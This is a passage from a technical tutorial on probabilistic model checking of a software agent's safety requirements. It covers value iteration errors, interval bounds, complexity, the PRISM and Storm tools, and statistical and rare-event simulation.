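This can make a requirement pass when it should fail. Let the MDP have its two original actions, and raise the inner threshold of the nested requirement from 20% to 22%:

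P≥0.95 [G ¬P≥0.22 [F harm]]

If the agent always chooses fast, it reaches harm from privileged with probability 0.2340, so privileged is still a dangerous state. The agent still enters it with probability 0.1818, so the requirement fails. In the MDP, however, the formula is true. There, P≥0.22 [F harm] means that harm is at least 22% likely under every policy, and always choosing careful lowers the probability from privileged to 0.2032. The checker therefore doesn't classify privileged as dangerous, and harm is the only state left to avoid. The probability of reaching harm is at most 0.0426, so the outer bound holds. This result appears to cover all policies, but always choosing fast violates the requirement.

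The cause is the negation. In a Markov chain, ¬P≥0.22 [F harm] and P<0.22 [F harm] are equivalent. In an MDP, the first is true if some policy keeps harm below 22%, while the second is true only if all policies do. An engineer who writes

P≥0.95 [G P<0.22 [F harm]]

gets the right warning: privileged fails the inner condition because fast reaches 0.2340, and the whole formula is false. If this version is true in an MDP, it is also true for each policy on its own.

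Formulas about the existence of a policy have a similar problem. In planning, some policy gives harm a probability of at least 4%, and some policy gives it a probability of at most 0.5%, but no policy does both. A checker that evaluates the two conditions separately and joins them with "and" would report that both are true. The algorithm in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* avoids this by recording which guarantees a single policy can provide together. If the policy is already known, an engineer can avoid the problem by building the induced chain first and checking the nested formula on it.

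### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration normally starts from 0 and approaches the answer from below, so the checker needs a rule for when to stop. The usual rule is to stop once no value changes by more than a small tolerance in one iteration. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, give 10⁻⁶ as the default in most probabilistic model checkers and point out that, in general, this tolerance has no formal relation to the error of the result.

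The stopping rule works for the software agent, where the error shrinks by a factor of 0.53 every two iterations and is slightly below 10⁻⁶ when the rule stops after 34 iterations. It fails for a system that stays in its current state with probability 1 − 10⁻⁷ and moves to harm or to a safe final state with probability 5·10⁻⁸ each. Rare events in a model with short time steps produce loops like this. By symmetry, the probability of ever reaching harm is 0.5, but the first iteration changes the value only from 0 to 5·10⁻⁸. This is well below the tolerance, so value iteration stops and returns a probability of almost zero.

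Some checkers offer a relative stopping rule, which compares the change with the current value. This rule works better for very small probabilities. In this example, the first relative change is 100%, so the rule doesn't stop the computation immediately, but it does stop it after about 950,000 iterations, when the value is about 0.045. A requirement of "harm at most 5%" would pass with either rule, although the true probability is ten times the limit.

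Stopping early underestimates the probability of harm, so a system can appear to meet a safety requirement that it violates. When the formula instead sets a lower bound on the probability of something good, such as finishing the task, stopping early makes the system look worse than it is, so the error is on the safe side.

Such errors also occur in less extreme models. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP in which the correct maximum probability was 0.75. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248. Reducing the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, but a user who didn't know the correct answer could not have told from the output which result was accurate enough. Researchers first demonstrated the problem on purpose-built models, and Hartmanns and Kaminski report that it has since appeared in benchmarks and real case studies.

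A small numerical error inside a nested formula can have a large effect on the result. For the agent that always chooses fast, suppose the inner threshold is 0.234, just below the true value of 11/47 (about 0.23404) from the state privileged. With a loose tolerance of 0.001, value iteration stops at 0.2326, which is 0.0014 too low. The checker then leaves privileged out of the dangerous states, so the outer probability drops from 0.1818 to about 0.04 and the agent passes a check it should clearly fail.

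### Bounds from above and below

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice in parallel. One run starts with 0 in every undecided state and its values rise, while the other starts with 1 and its values fall. The true probability always lies between the two values, so if the checker stops once they differ by less than 2ε in every state and returns the midpoint, the result is within ε of the true probability.

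For the agent that always chooses fast, the bounds for planning develop like this:

| Iterations | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0200 | 0.5500 |
| 4 | 0.0306 | 0.3115 |
| 16 | 0.0423 | 0.0485 |

After 16 iterations the whole interval is below 0.05, which proves that the agent meets the 5% limit. If the threshold still lay inside the interval, the checker would have to continue. A user can interrupt the computation at any time and keep the current interval, a property that *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) calls "anytime".

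In the system with the slow loop, the first iteration gives an interval from 0.00000005 to 0.99999995. This is too wide for the checker to stop there, but it needs about 131 million iterations to bring the error below 10⁻⁶. Quatmann and Katoen found that interval iteration gave a correct result in both PRISM and Storm after roughly 300,000 iterations on the MDP for which the tools had returned 0.7248.

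In an MDP, the upper bound can fail to converge to the true maximum unless the checker first transforms the model. Suppose the planning state offers an action "wait" that leads back to planning. The equation for the maximum becomes x(planning) = max(…, x(planning)). The value 1 satisfies this equation, so an upper bound that starts at 1 never falls, even though waiting forever doesn't cause harm. Planning with "wait" is an end component, a part of an MDP that some policy can stay in forever. The checker replaces each such component with a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. Hartmanns and Kaminski note that this transformation takes extra memory.

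Quatmann and Katoen proposed a way to get bounds without starting the second run at 1. For each state, their sound value iteration computes the probability of having reached the target within k steps and the probability of still being undecided after k steps. These give the fraction of decided runs from that state that reached the target. The highest and lowest fractions over all undecided states bound the probability that a run still undecided will eventually reach the target. In one step of the slow loop, harm has probability 5·10⁻⁸ and a decision of either kind has probability 10⁻⁷, so the fraction is 0.5. Because there is only one undecided state, the two bounds are equal, and the checker finds the answer after one iteration instead of 131 million. The gain was much smaller on practical benchmarks, about 20% on average.

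Optimistic value iteration (Hartmanns and Kaminski) first runs ordinary value iteration, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result. To test the guess, the checker applies the equations to it once. If no value increases, the guess is a valid upper bound, because the equations preserve order. Value iteration from 0 starts below the guess, so every iterate stays below it, and so does the limit.

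An engineer can carry out this test by hand. For the agent that always chooses fast, guess 0.05 for planning, 0.025 for editing and 0.24 for privileged. The equations turn these into

- 0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.0465 for planning,
- 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for editing, and
- 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24 for privileged.

No value has increased, so the probability of harm from planning is at most 5%. The three guessed numbers are a short proof that the requirement holds, and anyone with the transition table can verify it without trusting the software that found them. When a guess fails the test, as a guess close to zero would in the slow loop, the checker continues value iteration with a smaller tolerance and tries again. The method doesn't require transforming end components, but on difficult models it may need many attempts and can be slower than interval iteration.

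### Exact arithmetic and rounding errors

A checker that calculates with fractions can solve the equations exactly, as in 2/47 for planning, so rounding can't cause an error when the result is compared with a threshold. According to Hartmanns and Kaminski, Storm's exact mode combines policy iteration with Gaussian elimination, the standard method of solving linear equations by eliminating variables one at a time. They also describe rational search, which takes an approximate result from value iteration, finds a nearby fraction and tests whether it solves the equations exactly. In both methods the fractions can become very long, so exact arithmetic is practical only for relatively small MDPs.

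Larger models need ordinary floating-point numbers, which store about 16 significant digits and round off the rest. Even interval iteration can then return an interval that misses the true value, because rounding may push the lower bound up or the upper bound down. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which modern processors support, makes the interval slightly wider but ensures that it still contains the true value.

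The algorithm or the software can also contain a mistake. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports examples of both. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration had a subtle omission that affected only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. In the model checker mcsta, a version of interval iteration for expected costs and rewards never converged on some inputs.

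Kohlen and colleagues therefore proved interval iteration correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program whose small kernel checks every step of a proof. They started from the mathematical definition of an MDP and refined the algorithm in stages down to low-level code with directed rounding, proving at each stage that the new version remained correct. The resulting code runs inside mcsta at a speed competitive with unverified tools. An engineer who needs high assurance can use it to rule out most numerical errors, but not errors in the transition probabilities.

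### Counterexamples for a failed bound

One path to harm is enough to show that a design without probabilities violates "harm never happens", but refuting a probability bound usually takes several. A counterexample to P≤p [F harm] in a Markov chain is a set of finite paths to harm whose probabilities add up to more than p. A checker can build one by listing the most probable paths first.

For the agent that always chooses fast, the most probable path to harm has probability 0.02, which is enough to refute a limit of 1%. Refuting a limit of 3% takes three paths, with a total probability of 0.02 + 0.009 + 0.00405 = 0.03305. The second and third paths include one and two rounds of editing, respectively, before the privileged command. Refuting a limit of 4% takes 12 paths, many of which differ only in how often and in what order the agent edits files or uses privileged commands before the harmful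 one. As the limit approaches the true probability, the list gets longer and an engineer can learn less from reading it.

Loops cause most of this repetition, so a checker can report part of the model instead of a list of paths. It selects a few states and transitions whose probability of harm exceeds the limit, even when every path that leaves them is treated as harmless. For a limit of 2%, the states planning, privileged and harm are sufficient. The agent can move between planning and privileged any number of times, and the total probability of harm without any editing is 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.0217. An engineer can therefore see that the model violates the limit even if the agent never edits.

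When a lower bound fails, the evidence is a set of paths to states from which success is no longer possible. The agent finishes its task with a probability of about 0.957, so it fails P≥0.97 [F done]. The three paths that refute the 3% limit on harm also refute this bound.

A nested formula needs evidence at each level. The requirement to avoid states from which harm is at least 20% likely failed because the agent moves from planning to privileged with probability 0.1, above the allowed 0.05. Privileged is one of the states to avoid because it leads to harm with probability 0.2. These two transitions explain the whole failure, and they suggest that the agent must either use privileged commands less often or make each one safer.

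In an MDP, the checker must also report a policy, since the paths have no probabilities without one. It can usually choose, in each state, the action that produced the maximum value, but Forejt and colleagues explain that ties require care. If the planning state also offers "wait", then "fast" and "wait" both have the value 0.0426 once value iteration has converged, but a policy that always waits never reaches harm, so its probability of harm is 0. Their algorithm keeps "fast" because it records a new action during value iteration only if that action strictly improves the value. The reported policy is a worst case that a trained agent may never follow.

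## What exact checking costs and how to reduce it

Checking the five-state agent requires solving three equations, which an engineer can do by hand. Models of real systems can have billions of states. The amount of computation a check requires depends on the size of the model, the formula's length and its largest time limit.

### Cost by logic

Hansson and Jonsson's algorithm for checking PCTL on Markov chains runs in time polynomial in the number of states and transitions, and linear in the length of the formula and the largest step bound. A bounded until takes one matrix multiplication per step, so for the controller that makes ten decisions per second, a time limit of one day takes 864,000 multiplications. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*, showed that for both PCTL and PCTL*, the time stays polynomial in the size of the system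 when the system also contains nondeterministic choices.

LTL takes more computation to check because its temporal operators can nest freely. For an MDP, the checker first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels along a path and tracks how much of the requirement the path has met. The deadline counter that turned "recovers within K steps" into a reachability property is a small machine of this kind. As *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* explains, the checker then builds a product model, in which each state combines a state of the MDP with a state of the automaton, and analyses its end components. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For example, 2^(2^n) rises from 65,536 at n = 4 to about 4.3 billion at n = 5.

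Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, proved that no algorithm can avoid this double exponential on all MDPs. Their algorithm for Markov chains needs only a single exponential and no automaton. It modifies the chain step by step and simplifies the formula at the same time, until no temporal operators are left. They also point out that programs tend to be large and specifications short, so running time that grows quickly with the formula's length is often tolerable in practice.

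Partial observation is a harder obstacle. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy with restricted observations reaches a goal with more than a given probability when the number of steps is unlimited. Nain and Vardi describe games with partial information as undecidable in general, even with a single player. The difficulty is searching through all policies. If the policy is known and has finite memory, the chain it induces is finite and the checker can analyse it as usual.

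| Requirement | Markov chain | MDP, all policies | Primary source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCTL | polynomial in the model, linear in the formula and the largest step bound | the same | Hansson and Jonsson for chains, Bianco and de Alfaro for MDPs |
| LTL with a bound | polynomial in the model, exponential in the formula | polynomial in the model, doubly exponential in the formula | Courcoubetis and Yannakakis |
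| PCTL* | as for LTL | as for LTL | Bianco and de Alfaro for the growth in the model |
| Reachability under partial observation, no step limit | does not apply | undecidable | Madani, Hanks and Condon |

Checking PCTL* has the same complexity as checking LTL because the checker evaluates the innermost probability operators first and replaces them with labels, so each stage only requires checking an LTL formula.

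### Finding a policy that satisfies a formula

Model checking an MDP evaluates each probability operator separately, over all policies. A designer building a safe agent instead needs a single policy whose induced chain satisfies the whole formula. Finding such a policy is called synthesis, and its difficulty depends on which policies the designer allows.

| Policies allowed | Finding one that satisfies a PCTL formula |
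|---|---|
| memoryless, no random choices | NP-complete |
| memoryless, random choices | solvable in exponential time |
| any finite memory | undecidable |
| unlimited memory | undecidable |

"NP-complete" here means that a designer can quickly check a proposed policy by building its induced chain, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Both undecidability results come from *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2006), which constructs MDPs and formulas that a policy can satisfy only by simulating a Minsky machine, a very simple computer with counters. An algorithm that found such policies could solve problems about these machines that no algorithm can solve. The proof uses formulas in which some event must have probability exactly 5/8, though any number strictly between 0 and 1 would work. For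 policies without random choices, the problem becomes solvable in exponential time if the formula may only require that something eventually happens with probability 1, eventually happens with probability above 0, or stays true forever with probability 1.

Later papers disagree about some of these results. The overview table in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* lists the problem for PCTL with history-dependent policies as "Unknown". That entry is wrong, because PCTL can express "exactly 5/8" by combining "at least 5/8" and "at most 5/8". Song, Feng and Zhang describe the problem as undecidable, as do Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022) in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL*. For memoryless policies with random choices, Brázdil and colleagues claimed that the problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Bordais and colleagues found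 no convincing argument for this in the paper cited and accept only the exponential time limit.

Restricting the formula can make synthesis decidable. Song and colleagues proved this for "co-safe" formulas, which include those that require reaching a goal with at least a given probability. Bordais and colleagues give an algorithm for requirements that must hold in every reachable state and concern only a fixed number of steps ahead, such as "from every state, the system reaches a good state within 5 steps with probability at least 95%". The recovery requirement for the software agent has this form. The algorithm finds policies that use memory but not random choices, and it runs in doubly exponential time. If random choices are allowed, the problem is undecidable.

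An engineer who receives a trained policy doesn't have to solve any of these problems, because the policy is already fixed. The computation needed for exact checking then depends mainly on the size of the policy's induced chain.

### State-space explosion

A running time that is polynomial in the number of states can still be too long to be practical. Engineers define the states through the variables of a program, and each additional yes/no variable can double the number of states. Thirty such variables give 2^30, or about 10⁹, combinations, and twenty features with ten values each give 10²⁰. The running time is therefore exponential in the length of the program.

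In the Orchard game, a small change to the program can make the model almost a thousand times larger. With four kinds of fruit, four pieces of each and a raven five steps away, the rules give 22,469 states, in line with the "around 22,500" that Volk and colleagues report. Lengthening the program's list of fruit to eight kinds raises the number to about 21.9 million.

Value iteration takes roughly 72 bytes of memory per state if each state has four transitions. Each transition takes 12 bytes, 8 for its probability and 4 for the number of the next state. Another 8 bytes locate the state's transitions, and 16 bytes store its old and new values.

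| Model | States | Memory for one 8-byte value per state | Memory with transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard, four kinds of fruit | 22,469 | 0.18 MB | 1.6 MB |
| Orchard, eight kinds of fruit | 21.9 million | 175 MB | 1.6 GB |
| 30 yes/no variables | 1.07 billion | 8.6 GB | 77 GB |
| 20 features with ten values each | 10²⁰ | 800 million TB | over 7 billion TB |

A large server can hold a model with 30 yes/no variables, which has about a billion states. No computer can hold a model with 10^20 states, and a single iteration over it would take about 3,200 years at a billion states per second.

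These counts are upper limits, since the system may never reach most combinations. If the 30 variables record the steps of a checklist that the agent always completes in the same order, only 31 of the billion combinations occur. Checkers therefore start from the initial state and add next states until they find no new ones. Stormvogel, the Python library that Volk and colleagues use to build the Orchard model, works this way. The search doesn't end if the program contains a counter without an upper limit, so Stormvogel stops when the number of states passes a maximum that the user can change.

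### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram can store a huge set of states or transition matrix in little memory if the set or matrix has a regular structure. The diagram is a graph in which each decision node branches on the value of one variable. Every path follows the same variable order and ends at a result. The diagram saves space by storing identical parts only once.

For example, suppose a model has 15 files, each with one yes/no variable for whether the original exists and another for whether its backup exists. A diagram has to represent the set of states in which, for every file, the original and backup either both exist or are both missing. If the diagram tests each original immediately before its backup, it needs only 45 test nodes. If it tests all the originals first, it needs 98,301, because it has to keep a separate branch for every combination of originals until it tests the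 backups.

For a transition matrix, the diagram tests the variables of both the current and next states, and the results are probabilities. The model doesn't change, so every formula has the same answer. Whether the method helps depends on the variable order. Finding the best order is hard, so tools use rules of thumb, and an engineer can often save memory by declaring related variables next to each other.

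The method also fails when the results have little structure. During value iteration, nearly every state may have a different probability, and a diagram that stores a billion different values saves no memory. PRISM's hybrid engine avoids this by storing the matrix as a diagram and the values in an ordinary array, but each array still takes about 8 GB for a billion states.

### Merging equivalent states

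Two states of a Markov chain are bisimilar if they have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. A checker can replace each group with a single state without changing the answer to any PCTL or PCTL* formula that uses only those labels. In an MDP, bisimilar states must also have matching choices.

To find the groups, the checker starts with one group for each combination of labels and splits them until all states in a group have the same probability of moving to each group. Suppose a more detailed model of the software agent replaces editing with two states, "editing tests" and "editing source". The agent moves from planning to each with probability 0.45, and from either one it returns to planning with probability 0.5 or finishes with probability 0.5. If harm is the only label, the other five states start in one group. The checker splits off privileged,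 because only privileged leads to harm in one step. It then splits off planning, which leads to privileged, and finally done, which never leads to planning. The two editing states stay together, which gives the original five-state model.

Orchard has many more states that can be merged. A state with three apples and one cherry left gives the same chance of winning as one with one apple and three cherries. Merging all states that differ only in which fruit is which reduces the full game from 22,469 states to 1,979. But Volk and colleagues also label each state with a printout of its contents to help users inspect the model, and with those labels no two of these states are equivalent. According to the tutorial, modellers usually leave such labels out when the analysis has to scale.

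Learned policies can also remove the symmetry. If a trained player picks apples before cherries whenever it can choose, apples and cherries are no longer interchangeable in its induced chain. Estimated or learned probabilities also rarely match exactly. If the agent returned to planning from editing tests with probability 0.50 and from editing source with probability 0.51, the checker would have to keep the two states separate. The checker usually has to build the full model before merging states, so the method saves computing time but doesn't help with a model that is too large to build.

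### Exploring only part of the model

The checker can leave out parts of the model that are improbable enough and still obtain guaranteed bounds. It sets the probability of harm from every unexplored state to 0 to get a lower bound, and to 1 to get an upper bound.

Suppose the software agent moves from planning to an incident-response procedure with probability 0.001, and that modelling this procedure takes a million states. The probability of moving to privileged drops from 0.1 to 0.099 to make room for it. Writing u for the unknown probability of harm once the procedure starts, the equation for planning is

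x(planning) = 0.5292 x(planning) + 0.0198 + 0.001 u

The probability of harm is therefore 4.21% if u = 0 and 4.42% if u = 1. The agent meets the 5% limit whatever happens in the million states, so the engineer doesn't need to build them. The engineer would need to build at least some of them to check a limit of 4.3%.

Tools can use simulated runs or heuristics to choose which states to add next. The resulting bounds are certain, unlike an estimate from simulated runs, because the simulation only guides the search. The method works best when a small part of the model contains most of the probability. It saves little when the runs spread evenly over a very large number of states, or when the threshold is very low. To prove that harm has probability at most one in a million, the checker must explore until the probability of reaching an unexplored state is below one in a million. In an MDP, it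 must also consider policies that steer towards states most runs would never visit.

Partial exploration bounds only the probability that the search targets. To check a nested formula, the checker must also evaluate the inner formula at each state that matters to the outer operator, which may require exploring much more of the model.

### Abstraction and refinement

An abstraction merges states that are similar but not equivalent. The merged state can't have exact transition probabilities, so the checker uses ranges or extra choices that cover the transition probabilities of every original state. The result is again a lower and an upper bound.

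For example, suppose the software agent can edit any of 100 files and the probability of returning to planning afterwards is between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the file. The checker merges the 100 editing states into one with this range, producing an interval Markov model. If r is the probability of returning, the probability of harm is 0.02/(0.92 − 0.9r), so it lies between 3.6% and 5.3%. Because this range includes the 5% limit, the result doesn't settle whether the agent meets it.

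The checker can now refine the abstraction by splitting the merged state. Suppose half of the edits are to files with a return probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and half are to files with a return probability between 0.5 and 0.6. With a separate state for each half, the bounds become 3.9% and 4.7%, which proves that the agent meets the limit. The model has six states instead of 104.

If the upper bound computed on the abstraction is below the limit, the full model meets the limit too. A bound above the limit may only mean that the abstraction is too coarse, so the checker finds the policy or the probabilities that produced that bound and tests whether the full model allows them. If it doesn't, the checker splits the abstract states responsible and repeats the calculation.

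Merging the wrong states makes the bounds useless. If the checker merged planning and editing, the abstract model would let the agent behave as if it were always planning, so it might never finish, and the upper bound on harm would be 1. The agent could also behave as if it were always editing, so the lower bound would be 0. In the worst case, refinement splits almost all the merged states again, and checking the full model from the start would have taken less work. Neural network analysis uses similar bounds to enclose a controller's possible outputs over a region of inputs.

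### Checking components separately

Ten components with 100 states each have only 1,000 states between them, but the system they form can have 10²⁰. Compositional checking avoids building the combined model. The engineer states an assumption about one component, proves that the component meets it, and checks the rest of the system using the assumption in place of the component.

Suppose a filter with 10,000 states inspects every privileged command of the software agent. One command in five would cause harm if it ran. The assumption is that the filter lets each harmful command through with probability at most 0.1, whatever happened earlier. The engineer first checks this on the filter alone, for every possible sequence of commands. In the agent's model, a harmful command then leads to harm with probability at most 0.1, and otherwise the filter blocks it and the agent returns to planning. In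 the worst case,

x(planning) = 0.53 x(planning) + 0.02 × (0.1 + 0.9 x(planning))

which gives 0.002/0.452, or about 0.44%. The engineer has checked one model with 10,000 states and one with five, instead of a combined model with up to 50,000.

The filter's guarantee must hold whatever happened earlier, because a filter that misses 10% of harmful commands on average may miss every command of one particular kind. If all the agent's harmful commands are of that kind, the filter doesn't reduce the risk at all, and the probability of harm is still about 4.3%. An engineer also can't prove the filter safe by assuming that the agent behaves well and then prove that the agent behaves well by assuming that the filter is safe, unless a special proof rule justifies the circular reasoning.

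A compositional proof covers only the requirement the engineer derived from the assumption. The main difficulty is finding an assumption that is simple and strong enough. When components interact closely, an adequate assumption can be as complicated as the component it replaces.

### PRISM and Storm

PRISM and Storm each offer several engines, or ways to store and solve a model. The names "sparse" and "hybrid" refer to different methods in the two tools. *A Storm is Coming* (2017), a paper that introduced Storm, matched PRISM's sparse engine with Storm's hybrid engine, and PRISM's mtbdd engine with Storm's dd engine.

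| | PRISM | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Arrays throughout | explicit | sparse |
| Builds the model with decision diagrams, solves it with arrays | sparse | hybrid |
| Decision diagrams throughout | mtbdd | dd |
| Matrix as a diagram, values in an array | hybrid | no direct equivalent |
| Main input | PRISM language, lists of states and transitions | PRISM language, the JANI exchange format, lists of states and transitions, Python |

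An array engine is usually a sensible first choice for a model that fits in memory, especially if its probabilities come from data and have no regular structure. Decision diagrams are worth trying when the model consists of many similar components. For a learned policy, Storm's Python interface is convenient because the engineer can call the policy from the same program that builds the model.

In the 2017 comparison, Storm solved 361 of 380 tasks from PRISM's own benchmark suite, and PRISM solved 346. The tools could use up to eight cores at 2.0 GHz and 8 GB of memory. At the estimated 72 bytes per state, 8 GB holds about 110 million states stored as arrays. With the best engine for each task, Storm was faster on the great majority of tasks, and in exact arithmetic it was up to a thousand times faster. PRISM tended to be faster on large continuous-time models.

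Storm's developers ran that comparison themselves, but the QComp 2019 competition, summarised in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), compared Storm with other tools on 100 benchmark instances. Storm supported 96 of them, mcsta 86, EPMC 63 and PRISM 58. These figures reflect which kinds of model and property each tool accepts, not its speed. With default settings, Storm and PRISM had very close running times, and Storm was the fastest tool on a third of the instances it supported. When participants could choose settings for each instance, Storm was the fastest on half of those it supported. An engineer whose check runs out of time or memory should therefore try other engines and settings before simplifying the model.

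Both tools have changed since 2019, so these results are a weak guide to their current speed. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), the report on QComp 2023, the organisers shifted the competition's focus to advanced problems because more and more tools had begun to offer methods for them by the previous edition, QComp 2020. For a particular project, the most informative test is to run both tools on a small version of the model and increase one parameter at a time, such as the number of files or components, to see how quickly the time and memory grow.

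## Estimating the probability from simulated runs

When a model has too many states to check exactly, an engineer can often still simulate it. Statistical model checking generates random runs, checks each one against the path formula, and uses the results to estimate the probability or to test whether it meets a bound. For P≤0.05 [F harm], the simulator starts the software agent in the planning state, draws each next state using the model's probabilities, and stops when the run enters done or harm. A run that ends in harm counts as 1, and any other run counts as 0.

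The simulator needs to hold only one run in memory at a time. According to the PRISM manual page *Statistical Model Checking*, it works directly from the program that describes the model, without building the full set of states. The runs can also come from a real agent in a sandbox, as long as the engineer resets everything between runs. If one run leaves files behind that influence the next, the runs aren't independent and the formulas below don't apply.

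### How many runs an estimate needs

Let p be the true probability of harm and p̂ the share of N runs that end in harm. Hoeffding's bound limits the probability that p̂ is too high by ε or more to e^(−2Nε²). The same limit applies to an estimate that is too low, so the total probability of an error of at least ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this to at most δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

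With 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. An error of 0.01 then takes 18,445 runs, and an error of 0.001 takes about 1.84 million. Dividing the error by ten multiplies the number of runs by a hundred, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% multiplies it by only 2.7. The required number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states, although larger models may have longer runs.

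For the agent that always chooses fast, the exact probability of harm is 0.0426 and the limit is 0.05, a gap of about 0.0074. The estimate may be too high by as much as ε, and the upper end of the interval is another ε above the estimate. To get the upper end below 0.05 reliably, the engineer needs an ε of half the gap, or 0.0037, which takes about 135,000 runs.

Hoeffding's bound must hold for every p, including 0.5, where the results vary most. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that this interval needs at most 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01, and fewer when p is close to 0 or 1. For the software agent, about 12,000 runs would be enough to distinguish 0.0426 from 0.05, less than a tenth of the Hoeffding figure.

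Many tools use textbook intervals based on a normal approximation, which can fail badly for rare events. If no run ends in harm, the simplest such interval shrinks to the single point 0, however few runs there were. In an example from Budde and colleagues in which an average depends on a rare path, a nominal 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true value only about 39% of the time. They also warn against recomputing an interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough, because the early results that make it narrow may be misleading. In their survey, only two of ten tools used a provably sound default method when the user specified the error instead of the number of runs. An engineer should therefore check which method a tool uses before relying on its 95% intervals.

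### Stopping early with a sequential test

An engineer who only needs to know whether the agent meets the limit can often stop simulating much sooner. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Simmons use Wald's sequential probability ratio test to decide after each run whether to accept, reject or continue sampling.

The engineer first chooses an indifference region around the threshold, for instance from 4.5% to 5.5%. The test then computes the likelihood of the runs so far if the probability of harm is 5.5%, divided by their likelihood if it is 4.5%. This ratio starts at 1. Each harmful run multiplies it by 0.055/0.045, or about 1.22, and each harmless run multiplies it by 0.945/0.955, or about 0.99. The agent fails if the ratio reaches 19 and passes if it falls to 1/19. These limits keep the probability of a wrong answer to about 5%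 when the true probability is outside the region.

If no run is harmful, the agent passes after 280 runs. At the actual harm probability of 0.0426, the test takes about 1,900 runs on average. It takes more when the true probability is closer to the threshold. Younes and Simmons note that the number of runs has no fixed upper limit, though an engineer can set one with little effect on the error probabilities.

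The test doesn't guarantee its error rates inside the indifference region. An agent with a harm probability of 5.4% violates the limit and will usually fail, but only because 5.4% is close to the region's upper end. An agent at exactly 5% may pass or fail. If the engineer can't accept this, the region should lie entirely below the limit, for example from 4.5% to 5%. An agent at or above 5% then has at most about a 5% chance of passing, and the test takes about 5,400 runs on average for the software agent.

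### When harm is rare

If the probability of harm is p, then n runs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n harmless runs give a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. Showing that p is at most one in a million at this confidence level therefore takes about three million harmless runs. If one run ends in harm, it takes about 4.7 million runs in total, and the engineer must allow for this when planning the test.

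An agent that only just meets the limit, with a harm probability of exactly one in a million, has only a 5% chance of passing this test by completing three million runs without harm. For a 95% chance of passing, its harm probability must be no more than about one in 58 million.

Runs with language models are also slow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulation in which a language model controlled one of the agents. Twenty runs of 60 steps took 8,917 seconds, compared with about two seconds for the original simulation. At that speed, three million runs would take about 42 years on the same machine. Twenty runs were enough only because the estimated quantity varied little and the researchers accepted an interval 0.1 wide. They used MultiVeStA, whose default stopping rule Budde and colleagues classify as unsound.

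Developers of language models have the same problem with rare behaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's simulation of deployment loses resolution when events are rare enough. Searching for prompts that cause failures finds more failures, but the failure rate on deliberately chosen prompts isn't the probability of failure in normal use.

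### Importance sampling

Importance sampling simulates an altered model in which harm is more common. To correct for the change, it weights each harmful run by the run's probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one.

For example, an agent that always chooses the careful action takes the direct path from planning through privileged to harm with probability 0.002. The engineer can raise both transition probabilities to 0.5 in the simulation. A quarter of the runs then take this path, and each counts as 0.002/0.25 = 0.008 instead of 1. The average is still 0.002, but the same precision requires only about 1/166 as many runs.

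A bad choice of altered probabilities can hide a risk. Suppose editing can also lead straight to harm, with probability 0.002, so the two direct paths have a total probability of about 0.004. If the engineer raises the probability of moving from planning to privileged to 0.999, only one run in 500,000 takes the path through editing to harm. Such a run would have a weight of 990, but there is a 98% chance that a sample of 10,000 runs contains none. The estimate is then about 0.002, half the true value, and the results vary so little that the interval looks precise. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) notes that importance sampling can be much worse than ordinary simulation and that such cases are easy to find.

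Researchers have applied the method to two sources of randomness in language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) draws inputs at random and always takes the model's most probable output. On small transformers, importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both beat plain sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) fixes the prompt and estimates how often repeated sampling produces a harmful answer. It draws answers from a less safe model and weights them to match the target model. The main difficulty is finding an unsafe model that produces the same kinds of harm as the target, because any harm it doesn't produce disappears from the estimate, as the path through editing did in the example.

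Neither probability is the risk of a whole agent run, because a run also depends on the results of the agent's commands. The engineer can correct the weights for a change only if its original and altered probabilities are both known.

### Splitting

Splitting puts more simulation time into runs that get closer to harm and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the Fixed Effort variant, the engineer divides progress toward harm into levels and simulates a fixed number of runs from each level, starting from the states where earlier runs reached it.

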